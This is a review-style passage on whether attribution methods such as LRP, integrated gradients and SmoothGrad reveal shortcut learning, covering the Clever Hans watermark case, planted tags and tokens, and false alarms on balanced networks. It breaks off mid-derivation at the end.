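Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network first trained on a much larger set of photographs. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises small patches of the image and passes the summary to a linear classifier. They recognised horses about equally well, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector model.

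The network's LRP map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's highlighted the bottom-left corner, which contained a copyright watermark. The researchers then found similar watermarks on about 20% of the horse images. When they edited the watermark out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, but the neural network was almost unaffected. When they added the watermark to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector model's prediction changed to "horse".

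This intervention confirmed that the model relied on the watermark, but only in a few example pictures, with no score over a larger set. The meadow may also have made the car picture's classification easier to change, since the Fisher vector model often used an object's surroundings. The watermark cannot explain most of the model's success with horses, because four-fifths of the horse images had none. In many of those images, the maps highlighted hurdles and other parts of a riding competition.

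The case also lacked a proper comparison model. The neural network differed from the Fisher vector model in design, training data and the LRP rules that produced its maps, so the maps may have differed for reasons other than reliance on the watermark. A second Fisher vector model, trained on images without watermarks, would have shown how strongly LRP highlights a watermark that such a model ignores. *Feature salience* later repeated the watermark case with such controls.

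In the same study, people who looked through the heatmaps for all 20 classes missed another artefact. The neural network takes square images, so the software filled the borders by repeating the edge pixels. In aeroplane pictures this filling was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers discovered this with SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps so that a person can inspect each group. They confirmed it by changing the filling, which strongly affected the network's output. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (2026) offers tools for this kind of analysis and uses the horse images as an example.

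Lapuschkin and colleagues call such shortcuts "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

### A planted background

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted a background artefact by pasting every bird in their training images onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. They then trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. The network correctly classified 97% of sky and bamboo forest images that contained no animal.

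This intervention shows that the background alone was enough for the network to make its prediction. Showing that the network ignored the animal when both were present would have required pictures of birds in bamboo forests and dogs in the sky.

The researchers compared maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that assigns all importance to the background and none to the animal. Thirteen methods had an SSIM, a measure of visual similarity, between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two, a squared version of SmoothGrad and the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the image, scored below 0.08. Squares and variances concentrate high values in a few pixels, so these maps can look very different from an evenly filled background even if all their bright pixels are in the background.

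A second comparison weighted the ideal map by each method's own map of the background without the animal. All 15 methods scored at least 0.78, and the variance method, one of the two that had just failed, came first with 0.98. But because this compares each method with itself, a high score mainly shows that pasting in an animal hardly changes how the method treats the background.

Neither comparison included attribution maps from a network that did not rely on the background. The study therefore shows that most methods assigned high attribution to the background, but not that they did so because the network relied on it.

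### Tags, stripes and blur

In a 2022 paper, Adebayo and colleagues made the missing comparison. They trained networks to estimate a child's age group from a hand radiograph, to grade arthritis from a knee radiograph or to name the breed of a dog. They paired each of three artefacts with one class in the training images. For example, they put an "MGH" tag on the hand radiographs of children just before puberty. The other two artefacts were vertical stripes and a blurred background.

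They used a small convolutional network and a ResNet-50, and trained five networks with different random seeds for each condition. They confirmed by intervention which networks relied on an artefact and which did not ("normal" networks), using reliance scores with cut-offs of 0.85 and 0.1.

Let $E_r(x)$ be the map of image $x$ from a reliant network and $E_n(x)$ the map from a normal one. As before, $x \oplus a$ is the image with the artefact added. Let $g$ be the ideal map, which highlights only the artefact, and $S$ the SSIM between two maps. The measures are then

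$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{known-artefact detection} &= S\big(E_r(x \oplus a),\, g\big) \\
\text{cause for concern} &= S\big(E_r(x),\, E_n(x)\big) \\
\text{false alarm} &= S\big(E_n(x \oplus a),\, E_r(x \oplus a)\big) \\
\text{false alarm against the ideal map} &= S\big(E_n(x \oplus a),\, g\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

A good method has a high value for detection and low values for the other three.

The paper tests four methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients with a black baseline, and guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but passes only positive values back through each rectified linear unit. The table gives the average results for the tag and the blur. The paper has no full table for the stripes but describes the findings as similar to those for the tag.

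| Task and method | Tag: detection | Tag: concern | Tag: false alarm | Tag: false alarm against ideal | Blur: detection | Blur: concern | Blur: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Hand, SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Hand, integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
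| Hand, guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Knee, gradient | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Knee, SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Knee, integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Knee, guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Dogs, gradient | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
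| Dogs, SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Dogs, integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Dogs, guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

With the tag, every method's map resembled the ideal map at least moderately, and guided backpropagation did best on all three tasks. But the maps from normal networks resembled the ideal map almost as much. On average over the 12 rows, the detection value was only 0.08 higher than the normal networks' similarity. For the gradient on dog images, the normal networks' maps were more similar to the ideal map (0.76) than the reliant networks' maps were (0.71). Most of the apparent detection would therefore have occurred without any reliance. Guided backpropagation also produced the strongest false alarms.

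Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods cannot reliably reveal an artefact that the user does not know about. The values for "cause for concern" support this only for guided backpropagation, which reached 0.64 to 0.75. The other methods scored between 0.22 and 0.42, so the reliant and normal networks' maps of ordinary images looked different. That difference may still be useless as a warning, because two normal networks with different random seeds might also produce dissimilar maps. The paper gives no figure for this. An engineer who has just one network also has no normal network for comparison, so she can only judge whether its map of an untagged hand looks odd.

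Detection was much worse for the blur, with values between 0.13 and 0.35. Attribution methods also performed poorly on less visible changes in the label-changing experiments of Zhou and colleagues. Part of the problem may again be that the ideal map gives no credit to the rest of the image, although a network may compare the altered region with it.

The blur measurements also need to be repeated independently. The paper's appendix lists similarities of 0.49 to 0.92 for blurred hand radiographs, under an abbreviation that it does not define. Under the same abbreviation, the values for the tag are within about 0.1 of the detection values, but those for the blur are far higher than the 0.13 to 0.21 in the table above, and the paper does not explain why.

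### What people conclude from the maps

A map that highlights the right region helps only if the person who sees it draws the right conclusion. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in 2020 with 54 participants, who acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs with the network's predictions and maps from one of three methods, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend selling the network.

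For a normal network, the median ratings were 4 with the gradient, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For the network that relied on the background, the medians were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants said that this network's maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended it. Participants were more decisive about a network trained on partly wrong labels, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but they mostly cited its predictions rather than the maps as their reason.

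The paper's summary, that participants failed to identify defective networks from attributions, is somewhat too harsh for the background artefact, because two of the three medians fell by two points. Participants seem to have noticed the highlighted background without being sure that it was a fault.

The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Adebayo and colleagues randomly assigned them to two groups and told only one about possible artefacts. Some participants saw only a dog-breed classifier's predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad maps, concept scores from TCAV, or the training images that most influenced a prediction. TCAV measures how strongly the score for a class responds to a concept, such as "hospital tag", which the user defines with example pictures. The table gives the median ratings on the same scale.

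| What participants saw | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Reliant network, not told | Reliant network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

SmoothGrad maps lowered the median rating of the reliant network to 3, the middle of the scale, compared with 4 for people who saw only the predictions. This was not enough to make people reject the network. Knowing about possible artefacts did not lower the rating further, although the SSIM results suggest that this knowledge should help.

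Only the participants who had both the warning and the concept scores gave the reliant network a median rating below 3. Concept scores suit this situation because they can test for the artefact directly, but someone first has to collect pictures of it and define it as a concept. TCAV did not expose reliance on the tag when the researchers tested only ordinary clinical concepts, and it detected reliance on blur poorly even when they tested for blur.

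### Planted words

Text allows a cleaner scoring rule than images, because the experimenter knows exactly which words carry the shortcut. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted invented tokens in film reviews and Wikipedia comments, and trained two kinds of network on them, BERT (a transformer) and an LSTM (an older design that reads a text in sequence). They used three kinds of shortcut:

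- **Single token:** one invented token always goes with the positive label and another with the negative.
- **Token in context:** these tokens determine the label only if a third invented token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** two invented tokens both appear, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The modified examples added 20% to each dataset, so the networks still had to learn the ordinary task. For the shortcuts with several tokens, the researchers also put one of the tokens alone into some ordinary texts and left the labels unchanged. This prevented the networks from treating the mere presence of an unusual token as evidence.

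To confirm that the networks relied on the shortcut, the researchers inserted it into every text of a test set and let it determine the label. Networks trained with the shortcut were at least 99.7% accurate on these texts, while networks trained on the original data were 50% accurate, as expected from guessing. On ordinary texts, the networks trained with the shortcut lost at most 0.6 percentage points of accuracy on average, so an engineer would not have found the shortcut by checking accuracy on those texts.

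Bastings and colleagues then ranked the tokens of each text by their attribution and used two measures. With $k$ shortcut tokens in each text, precision at $k$ is the share of the top $k$ places that they occupy. The mean rank is how far down the list one has to go, on average, to find all of them:

$$\text{p@}k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\text{top}_k(x) \cap G(x)|}{k}, \qquad \text{rank} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \min\{r : G(x) \subseteq \text{top}_r(x)\}$$

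Here $D$ is the test set, $G(x)$ is the set of shortcut tokens in text $x$, and $\text{top}_r(x)$ contains the $r$ highest-scoring tokens. If a method ranks the two tokens of an ordered pair first and sixth, its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 6.

The results depended heavily on details that users rarely think about, such as how the software scores each token. A network represents a token as a list of numbers, so the token's gradient is also a list, which the software has to reduce to a single score. For a gradient of (3, −3), the mean is 0, the sum of absolute values is 6, and the Euclidean length is 4.2, so the same token could rank last by one formula and first by another. The study included six versions of the gradient method and eight of integrated gradients. Some popular versions did badly even on simple shortcuts, whereas a method that earlier researchers had judged too simplistic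 worked very well for BERT.

In one film review, the gradient's Euclidean length ranked the word "eastwood" highest, gradient times input and LIME ranked it lowest, and integrated gradients put it in between. An engineer who suspected that the network relied on actors' names would get conflicting evidence from these methods.

Even when a method ranks the right tokens highly, it does not reveal the rule that the model applies to them. For example, a map that highlights both tokens of an ordered pair does not show that their order matters. The invented tokens are also as conspicuous in a text as a hospital tag is on a radiograph. The researchers had networks that did not rely on the tokens, but they used those networks only to check that nothing else in the test set predicts the label. Running the attribution methods on those networks too would have shown how highly the methods rank a token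 that merely looks unusual.

### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

All the networks so far learned their shortcuts from labels. Many current systems instead use small classifiers that other people train on top of a shared model, which learned to represent images without labels for the final task. If the shared model emphasises an artefact, every classifier built on it may inherit the problem. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such cases with BiLRP, an extension of LRP that explains why a model represents two images as similar. BiLRP splits the similarity into contributions from pairs of regions, one in each image.

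They first trained a COVID-19 classifier on top of PubMedCLIP, a model for medical images. Their chest X-rays came from a large American collection with no COVID cases and a smaller mixed collection. The classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6% overall but wrongly diagnosed COVID in 40% of the COVID-negative images from the mixed collection. According to BiLRP, PubMedCLIP represented pairs of COVID images as similar because of printed text that appeared on both. The high error rate fits that explanation, but it comes from a comparison of existing groups of patients. Editing the text out of the images would have tested the explanation directly.

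For CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on images with captions, BiLRP highlighted a logo in the corner of two pictures of garbage trucks. To test whether CLIP relied on the logo, the researchers inserted it into every image of a truck-classification task, and accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Inserting a neutral mark of the same size would have shown how much of this drop came from the logo itself. Two other models trained without labels, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, used the truck rather than the logo. In pictures of fish, however, BiLRP highlighted the people holding the fish for all three models. Accuracy for SimCLR and Barlow Twins fell by 4 to 8 points on a balanced set in which every picture contained a person. This is weaker evidence than an intervention like the logo test, because pictures with people may be harder to classify.

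The same paper has an example of a diffuse artefact that attributions did help to find. A program for detecting factory defects compared each new picture with stored pictures $u_j$ of intact products, and used a smoothed minimum of the squared distances as its anomaly score:

$$f(x) = \operatorname{softmin}_j\, \|x - u_j\|^2$$

(This program is not a neural network, but LRP can explain it too.) The pixel maps mostly highlighted the actual defects, with a vague remainder spread over the background. To find out what that remainder was, Kauffmann and colleagues converted each image into frequencies with a transform $T$ and then back again before giving it to the program:

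$$f(x) = f\big(T^{-1}(Tx)\big)$$

The output stays the same, but LRP can now assign scores to the frequencies $Tx$ instead of only to the pixels. The unexplained part came mostly from high frequencies, the fine grain of the image.

They tested this by resizing the images with a better algorithm that smooths away the fine grain. All the anomaly scores fell, and the share of defective products that the model missed rose from 4% to 26%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. This confirmed that the model relied on something no person would have seen in the images. It also suggests why attribution maps struggle with blur. Pixel scores spread a diffuse artefact over the whole image, while frequency scores can concentrate it in one place. However, the engineer still has to choose frequencies as her features, and she is more likely to do so if she already suspects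 that fine detail matters.

### When a highlighted background is not a fault

People who search attribution maps for shortcuts usually assume that a healthy network relies on the object and an unhealthy one on the background. *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance* (Sielemann, Barner and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with computer-generated images of 82 German traffic signs. One version of the data showed each sign in its likely surroundings, such as a wild animal warning in the countryside, and the other used random surroundings. The researchers made both versions at three levels of camera variation and trained three networks on each (two sizes of ConvNeXt, and a ResNet-50).

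They measured the share of positive attribution that fell on the sign, which they call the pixel ratio:

$$\text{pixel ratio} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{sign}} \max(\phi_i, 0)}{\sum_i \max(\phi_i, 0)}$$

With Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that treats the network as a black box, the ratio was lower after training on likely surroundings in eight of nine comparisons, as one would expect if those networks used the background more. The differences were small, at most 0.026. The paper computed attributions for a single trained network per condition, so its narrow confidence intervals reflect only the number of test images. The agreement between comparisons is better evidence, because a fair coin has about a 2% chance of landing heads at least eight times in nine tosses. With Grad-CAM, the ratio was also lower in seven of nine comparisons, with differences of up to 0.128.

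That largest difference came from the smaller ConvNeXt with a fixed frontal camera. Grad-CAM placed 18% of the attribution outside the sign after training on random surroundings, and 31% after training on likely ones. To measure how much the second network relied on the background, Sielemann and colleagues tested it on signs in random surroundings, and its accuracy fell from 99.86% to 99.75%. The network trained on random surroundings was also 0.05 points less accurate on these signs than on signs in likely surroundings, so only about 0.06 points of the second network's drop reflect what it had learned about backgrounds. That is roughly 30 signs in a test set of 49,200 images. The large shift in attribution came with a very small change in accuracy, although the network may rely on the background more than this suggests, because accuracy doesn't measure changes in confidence.

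The task also affected the maps. Networks that had to distinguish signs of only one shape (round, triangular or rectangular) put 3 to 8 percentage points more of their Kernel SHAP attribution on the sign than networks that had to handle all shapes. Sielemann and colleagues suggest that a network needs the edge between sign and background to recognise a shape, so some attribution outside the sign is legitimate. The surroundings where a sign is likely to appear are also a legitimate clue if the network will be used on real roads. Networks trained with such surroundings did slightly but consistently better on test images with the same kind of surroundings.

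## Do attributions flag artefacts that the model does not rely on?

Several common attribution methods flag artefacts that the model does not rely on. In a controlled experiment with photographs of cats and dogs, five methods highlighted a watermark whether or not it had helped the networks to tell the animals apart. It is less clear how much of this highlighting is a false alarm, because a network can react to a mark, or correct for it, without using it as a shortcut.

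Yang and Kim had already reported in 2019 that some methods are more likely than others to highlight features that matter little to the model. In the 2022 tests by Adebayo and colleagues, attribution maps from networks that did not rely on a hospital tag resembled the ideal map of the tag almost as much as maps from networks that did. The horse watermark case lacked a proper comparison of this kind.

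### Watermarked cats and dogs

*Feature salience* repeated the watermark case and added the controls it had lacked. Benedict Clark, Marta Oliveira, Rick Wilming and Stefan Haufe used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and trained 25 small convolutional networks on each of three versions of the dataset: confounded (the watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats), balanced (the watermark on half of each class) and unmarked.

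The watermark is a pale, translucent logo with a line of text. If a pixel has brightness $x$ between 0 (black) and 1 (white), the marked pixel has brightness

$$x' = 1 - w(1 - x)$$

where $w$ is between 0.2 and 0.4 in the logo and the text. With $w = 0.2$, a black pixel becomes 0.8 and a white one stays at 1. The mark therefore brightens the area and squeezes its contrast to a fifth, but the picture underneath is still there.

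The researchers measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Trained on | Tested on confounded images | Tested on balanced images | Tested on unmarked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded images | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced images | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
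| Unmarked images | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The confounded networks used the mark, since their AUROC fell from 0.923 to 0.790 when the mark was no longer correlated with the class. They also used the animals, since a model that detected only the mark would score lower, reaching 0.80 on the confounded images and 0.5 on the balanced ones. The balanced networks did about equally well on all three test sets.

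### How much importance the watermark received

The five methods were integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP, the ε and αβ variants of LRP, and deconvolution. Gradient SHAP estimates Shapley values from gradients at random points between a baseline and the input. The αβ variant, unlike the ε variant, weights positive and negative contributions differently. Deconvolution sends the class score back through the network and drops negative signals on the way. The controls were the Laplace edge filter and the raw image.

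The table shows how much adding the mark raised the relative importance of the marked area, averaged over cats and dogs. A relative importance of 1 means that the area's pixels score no higher than average.

| Method | Confounded networks | Balanced networks | Networks trained without marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.74 | 0.65 | 1.19 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.72 | 0.63 | 1.15 |
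| LRP-ε | 0.75 | 0.64 | 1.05 |
| LRP-αβ | 1.02 | 0.72 | 1.88 |
| Edge filter | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Raw image | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

For integrated gradients, the mark raised relative importance by 0.74 in networks that used it as a shortcut and by 0.65 in networks for which it was unrelated to the class, so only 0.09 of the rise is due to the shortcut. This difference was largest for LRP-αβ, at 0.30. With every method, the rise was greatest in networks trained without the mark.

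With the mark present, the relative importance under integrated gradients averaged 1.85 in confounded networks, 1.68 in balanced ones and 2.38 in those trained without marks. The mark covers 12% of the image, so it received about 22%, 20% and 29% of the total attribution, respectively. An engineer would hardly notice the difference between 22% and 20% in a heatmap. Flagging networks with scores above some threshold would mostly catch those trained without marks before those with the shortcut.

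Because the mark was always in the same place, a faithful method should also score the empty area higher in confounded networks. Integrated gradients scored it 1.11 in confounded networks and 1.04 in balanced ones, so this effect was also small. The researchers repeated the experiment with the mark at random positions and found much the same pattern.

The presence of the mark explains 42% to 72% of the variance in relative importance, depending on the method and the networks compared. Whether the training data were confounded or balanced explains only 2% to 3%.

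The second figure understates how well the methods perform because it pools images with and without the mark, and the large difference between these groups inflates the total variance. For marked images alone, the paper's means and standard errors imply that confounded versus balanced training explains roughly 10% to 20% of the variance. That is still too little for a diagnosis. If two marked images were picked at random, one from each kind of network, the confounded network would have the higher integrated-gradients score only about 70% of the time.

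### The same pictures with inverted numbers

The researchers then reversed the colour coding, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white. The pictures looked the same to a person, and networks trained on the new numbers were just as accurate, but the mark's effect on several of the attributions reversed. With Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the mark now lowered the importance of its area in all three kinds of network. With integrated gradients, adding it lowered the area's importance in the confounded and balanced networks and made no visible change in the third kind. With deconvolution and LRP-αβ, adding it still raised the area's importance.

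Under this coding, integrated gradients gives the watermark's area less importance when the watermark is present, even in networks that use it, so an engineer could miss a real shortcut.

For integrated gradients, the reversal has a simple cause. Let $u = 1 - x$ be the inverted pixel values and $g(u) = f(1 - u)$ the same network expressed in them. With a baseline of zero, the score of a pixel is

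$$u_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g(\alpha u)}{\partial u_i}\,d\alpha = (x_i - 1)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(1 - \alpha(1 - x)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The right-hand side is integrated gradients in the original coding with a white baseline instead of a black one, so inverting the numbers is equivalent to changing the baseline. The mark is pale, so a white baseline lowers its score.

This makes "salience" a misleading name for what drives these scores, because the logo is equally conspicuous to a person under both codings. The paper uses the word to mean either high intensity or high local contrast, and concludes from the inverted images that intensity matters more. For integrated gradients, "distance from the baseline" would be more exact.

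The agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because three of the five are closely related. Gradient SHAP with a single black baseline uses random sampling to estimate nearly the same average as integrated gradients. Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP-ε is equivalent to gradient times input on simple ReLU networks, so it multiplies by the pixel value, as the other two do.

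### Lightness instead of a watermark

The researchers also tested a nuisance that, unlike a watermark, affects the whole image. They used 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles from the COCO collection. They represented each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation, and adjusted the lightness of every image to a standard distribution with an average of one half. In the confounded data, they darkened half of the animal pictures to an average lightness of one third and brightened half of the vehicle pictures to two thirds. In the balanced data, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter.

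The shortcut was much stronger here. Confounded networks had an AUROC of 0.968 on confounded images but only 0.643 on balanced ones. Balanced networks had AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.90 on every test set.

The measure was the attribution to the lightness channel, relative to the average of the three channels. With four of the five methods, this value was highest for brightened images and lowest for darkened ones, regardless of the network's training data. The formula for integrated gradients again predicts this, because doubling the lightness doubles the channel's score if the gradients stay the same.

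A faithful method should instead assign lightness more importance in both darkened and brightened images, because a confounded network uses darkness as evidence for an animal and brightness as evidence for a vehicle. Deconvolution showed this pattern, with scores that rose slightly for both kinds of image in the confounded networks and did not visibly shift in the others. The remaining methods' scores contained some trace of the shortcut, since they separated bright from dark images more widely in confounded networks, especially with LRP-αβ.

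### Which of these are false alarms?

The paper concludes that the attributions depend mainly on low-level properties of the test image, which are largely independent of the model. It adds that informativeness and novelty may still contribute. The accuracy table suggests that novelty is an important contributor, at least for networks trained without marks.

These networks' AUROC fell from 0.898 to 0.871 when half of the test images had the mark. The mark hiding part of the picture cannot explain much of this loss, because the balanced networks lost less than 0.01 under the same change. Most of it must come from the networks' reaction to something unfamiliar. The AUROC was even lower, at 0.847, on the confounded test images, where most of the marks are on pictures of dogs. If the mark had only made the pictures harder to recognise, it would hardly matter which animal was in the marked pictures.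 The mark therefore seems to push these networks towards "cat" on average.

The watermark does change the networks' output, and part of its high attribution is faithful. Engineers can even use it to anticipate that a network may go wrong if watermarks turn up in practice. But they would be mistaken to conclude that the network had learned a shortcut.

The balanced networks are the fairer test of false alarms, because the mark hardly affects their accuracy. The objection here is suppression, as in the two-channel sensor of Gjølbye and colleagues, where the model uses an uninformative channel to cancel drift. A network could recover the picture under the watermark by calculating

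$$x = 1 - \frac{1 - x'}{w}$$

For $w = 0.2$, this multiplies the contrast by five. The network would then depend strongly on the marked pixels, and a faithful attribution map would highlight them.

The researchers expected suppression to produce higher scores in balanced networks than in those trained without marks, but found the opposite. This does not rule suppression out, because the networks trained without marks have a different reason for scoring high. A better test would put the mark on a plain border, where there is no picture to recover. Suppression may contribute to the relative importance of 1.68 that integrated gradients gave the mark in balanced networks, but the edge filter, which does not use the network, gave it 1.69.

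The study also reports no reliance scores. AUROC measures how well a network ranks a whole set of images, so it doesn't show how often the watermark changes an individual prediction. The watermark gave the confounded networks only a modest advantage on confounded images, with an AUROC of 0.923 against 0.887 for the balanced networks. Even a perfectly faithful attribution method might therefore show only a small difference between the two groups. The lightness study partly answers this objection, because its scores also followed brightness even though the shortcut was strong.

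Taking absolute values may have hidden another difference between the networks. The mark is evidence for "dog" in confounded networks but seems to favour "cat" in networks trained without marks. Its signed scores for the class "dog" might therefore have been positive in the confounded networks and negative in the others, but with absolute values both count as high importance.

The researchers also tested only one small type of network, left all methods at their default settings, and did not try occlusion or Grad-CAM. They defend the defaults by arguing that an engineer has no known answer to tune a method against. They did not measure how much attribution fell on the animals, which could have scored higher than the mark.

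### The reply that attributions describe the model

Defenders of attribution can answer that the methods are only meant to find features that affect the output, whether or not those features are informative. This distinction predates the watermark study. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare the two usual ways of filling in missing features for Shapley values. Drawing the missing features without regard to the remaining ones makes the Shapley values true to the model, while drawing them to fit the remaining ones makes the Shapley values true to the data. They found that one choice worked better for credit risk and the other for biological discovery, and concluded that neither is right in general.

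Haufe and colleagues reply that a method must identify which features are associated with the label before anyone can use it to find confounds. That is true when the aim is to find confounds in the data. An engineer debugging one network only needs attributions that are faithful to the model, because a confound that the network does not use does no harm.

Even if an attribution is faithful, a highlighted watermark does not show that the network has learned a shortcut. People usually draw that conclusion, but the balanced networks produce the same kind of heatmap without having learned a shortcut. A correct score measures the effect of replacing the marked pixels with black, whereas the engineer wants to know what would happen if the watermark were gone.

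She could ask that question directly by using the unmarked copy of the image as the baseline for integrated gradients. By completeness, the scores then add up to the effect of the mark:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x \oplus a) - f(x)$$

This sum is zero for a network that doesn't react to the mark. However, computing it requires the unmarked copy, and anyone who has that copy can run the network on both images and compare the outputs.

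### Shapes on designed backgrounds

Cats and dogs leave one thing uncontrolled, since nobody knows which parts of the animals the networks used. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, had earlier designed the whole image. Each is 64 by 64 pixels and contains a T-shaped piece, an L-shaped piece or both, made of four square blocks. In most of their tasks they add the shape to a background:

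$$x = \alpha \cdot \text{shape} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{background}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how clearly the shape stands out. There are four tasks:

- **Linear:** the network distinguishes a T near the top left from an L near the bottom right.
- **Multiplicative:** the same shapes change the background by multiplication instead of addition.
- **Moving shapes:** the T or L appears at a random position and in a random rotation.
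- **Combination:** both shapes appear, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match.

The background is independent random noise, smoothed noise in which neighbouring pixels are similar, or a photograph. Clark and colleagues trained a linear model (for the linear task only), a fully connected network and a convolutional network, and adjusted $\alpha$ until average accuracy was at least 80%. They then compared 16 attribution methods with two edge filters, random scores and the raw image.

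The methods usually did worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise. With smoothed noise, the Laplace filter beat nearly all of them on the moving shapes and the combination task. No method was best on every task. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which were developed partly with suppressors in mind, did well on the linear task and best on the combination task, but worse on the moving shapes. Two networks that solved the same task equally well could produce very different maps.

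Clark and colleagues count all attribution outside the shapes as false, because background pixels have no association with the class. But their accuracy figures suggest that the models use these pixels. The linear model was right 89.7% of the time on independent noise with $\alpha = 0.03$, and always right on smoothed noise, even though the shape was fainter ($\alpha = 0.02$). This is probably because neighbouring pixels reveal the noise under the shape, so a model can subtract it. Much of the attribution counted as false may therefore correctly mark pixels that the model uses.

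Smoothed noise also favours the edge filter. The filter responds weakly where brightness changes gradually, so it removes most of the background and leaves the outline of the shape. It would do less well on a cluttered photograph. Clark and colleagues also caution that they had to make the moving shapes very conspicuous before the networks could learn them.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with busier backgrounds. CAM stands for class activation map, the family of methods that includes Grad-CAM. The benchmark images show circles, squares and triangles, each filled or empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes have the same distribution of backgrounds, and the test backgrounds do not occur in training. The four networks, two of them convolutional designs from before 2016 and two more recent,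 reached about 99% accuracy. The researchers therefore treat any attribution to the background as an error.

This inference has the same weakness as the one in *XAI-TRIS*. An uninformative background can still help a network find the edge of a shape. To recognise an empty circle, a network also has to check that the inside, which is background, is not filled. High accuracy also does not show which pixels the network used, as Zhang and colleagues argued.

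Domeniconi and colleagues mainly studied which scores for attribution maps can be trusted, so they do not report how often each method highlights the background. Their results do show how a bad score can hide false alarms. A common measure called Average Drop keeps the highlighted parts of an image, masks the rest, and records how much the network's confidence falls. Highlighting extra background is unlikely to lower confidence, because it leaves more of the image visible. A map that highlights the whole image gets the best possible score.

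On 1,000 ordinary photographs, a map that gave almost every pixel the same middling value scored about as well on Average Drop as real attribution methods. Average Drop also had the weakest correlation with the known answers in the benchmark. ROAD, which did better, compares how confidence changes when the highest-scoring pixels are removed first and when the lowest-scoring ones are. Because ROAD uses only the order of the pixels' scores, it cannot distinguish a faint background from a bright one if the order stays the same. The paper's own measure, ARCC, combines ROAD with two measures that depend on the size of the scores, and it agreed best with the known answers for the shapes.

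In *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, Budding, Eitel and Ritter placed artificial lesions on slices of brain scans and on Perlin noise, a computer-generated texture that resembles clouds. The heatmaps varied strongly with both the saliency method and the background. A method that passes on one kind of background therefore needs to be tested again on the images an engineer intends to use it for.

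### Networks with random weights

The simplest control for an attribution method is a network with random weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. Some methods, such as guided backpropagation, produced almost the same map of the object's edges after the weights were randomised. The maps from other methods, including the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, changed clearly.

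A linear model shows why a map can look sensible without any learning. Let $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, with random weights from the same distribution, centred on zero. Gradient times input gives pixel $i$ the absolute score $|w_i|\,x_i$. Averaged over many such networks, this is

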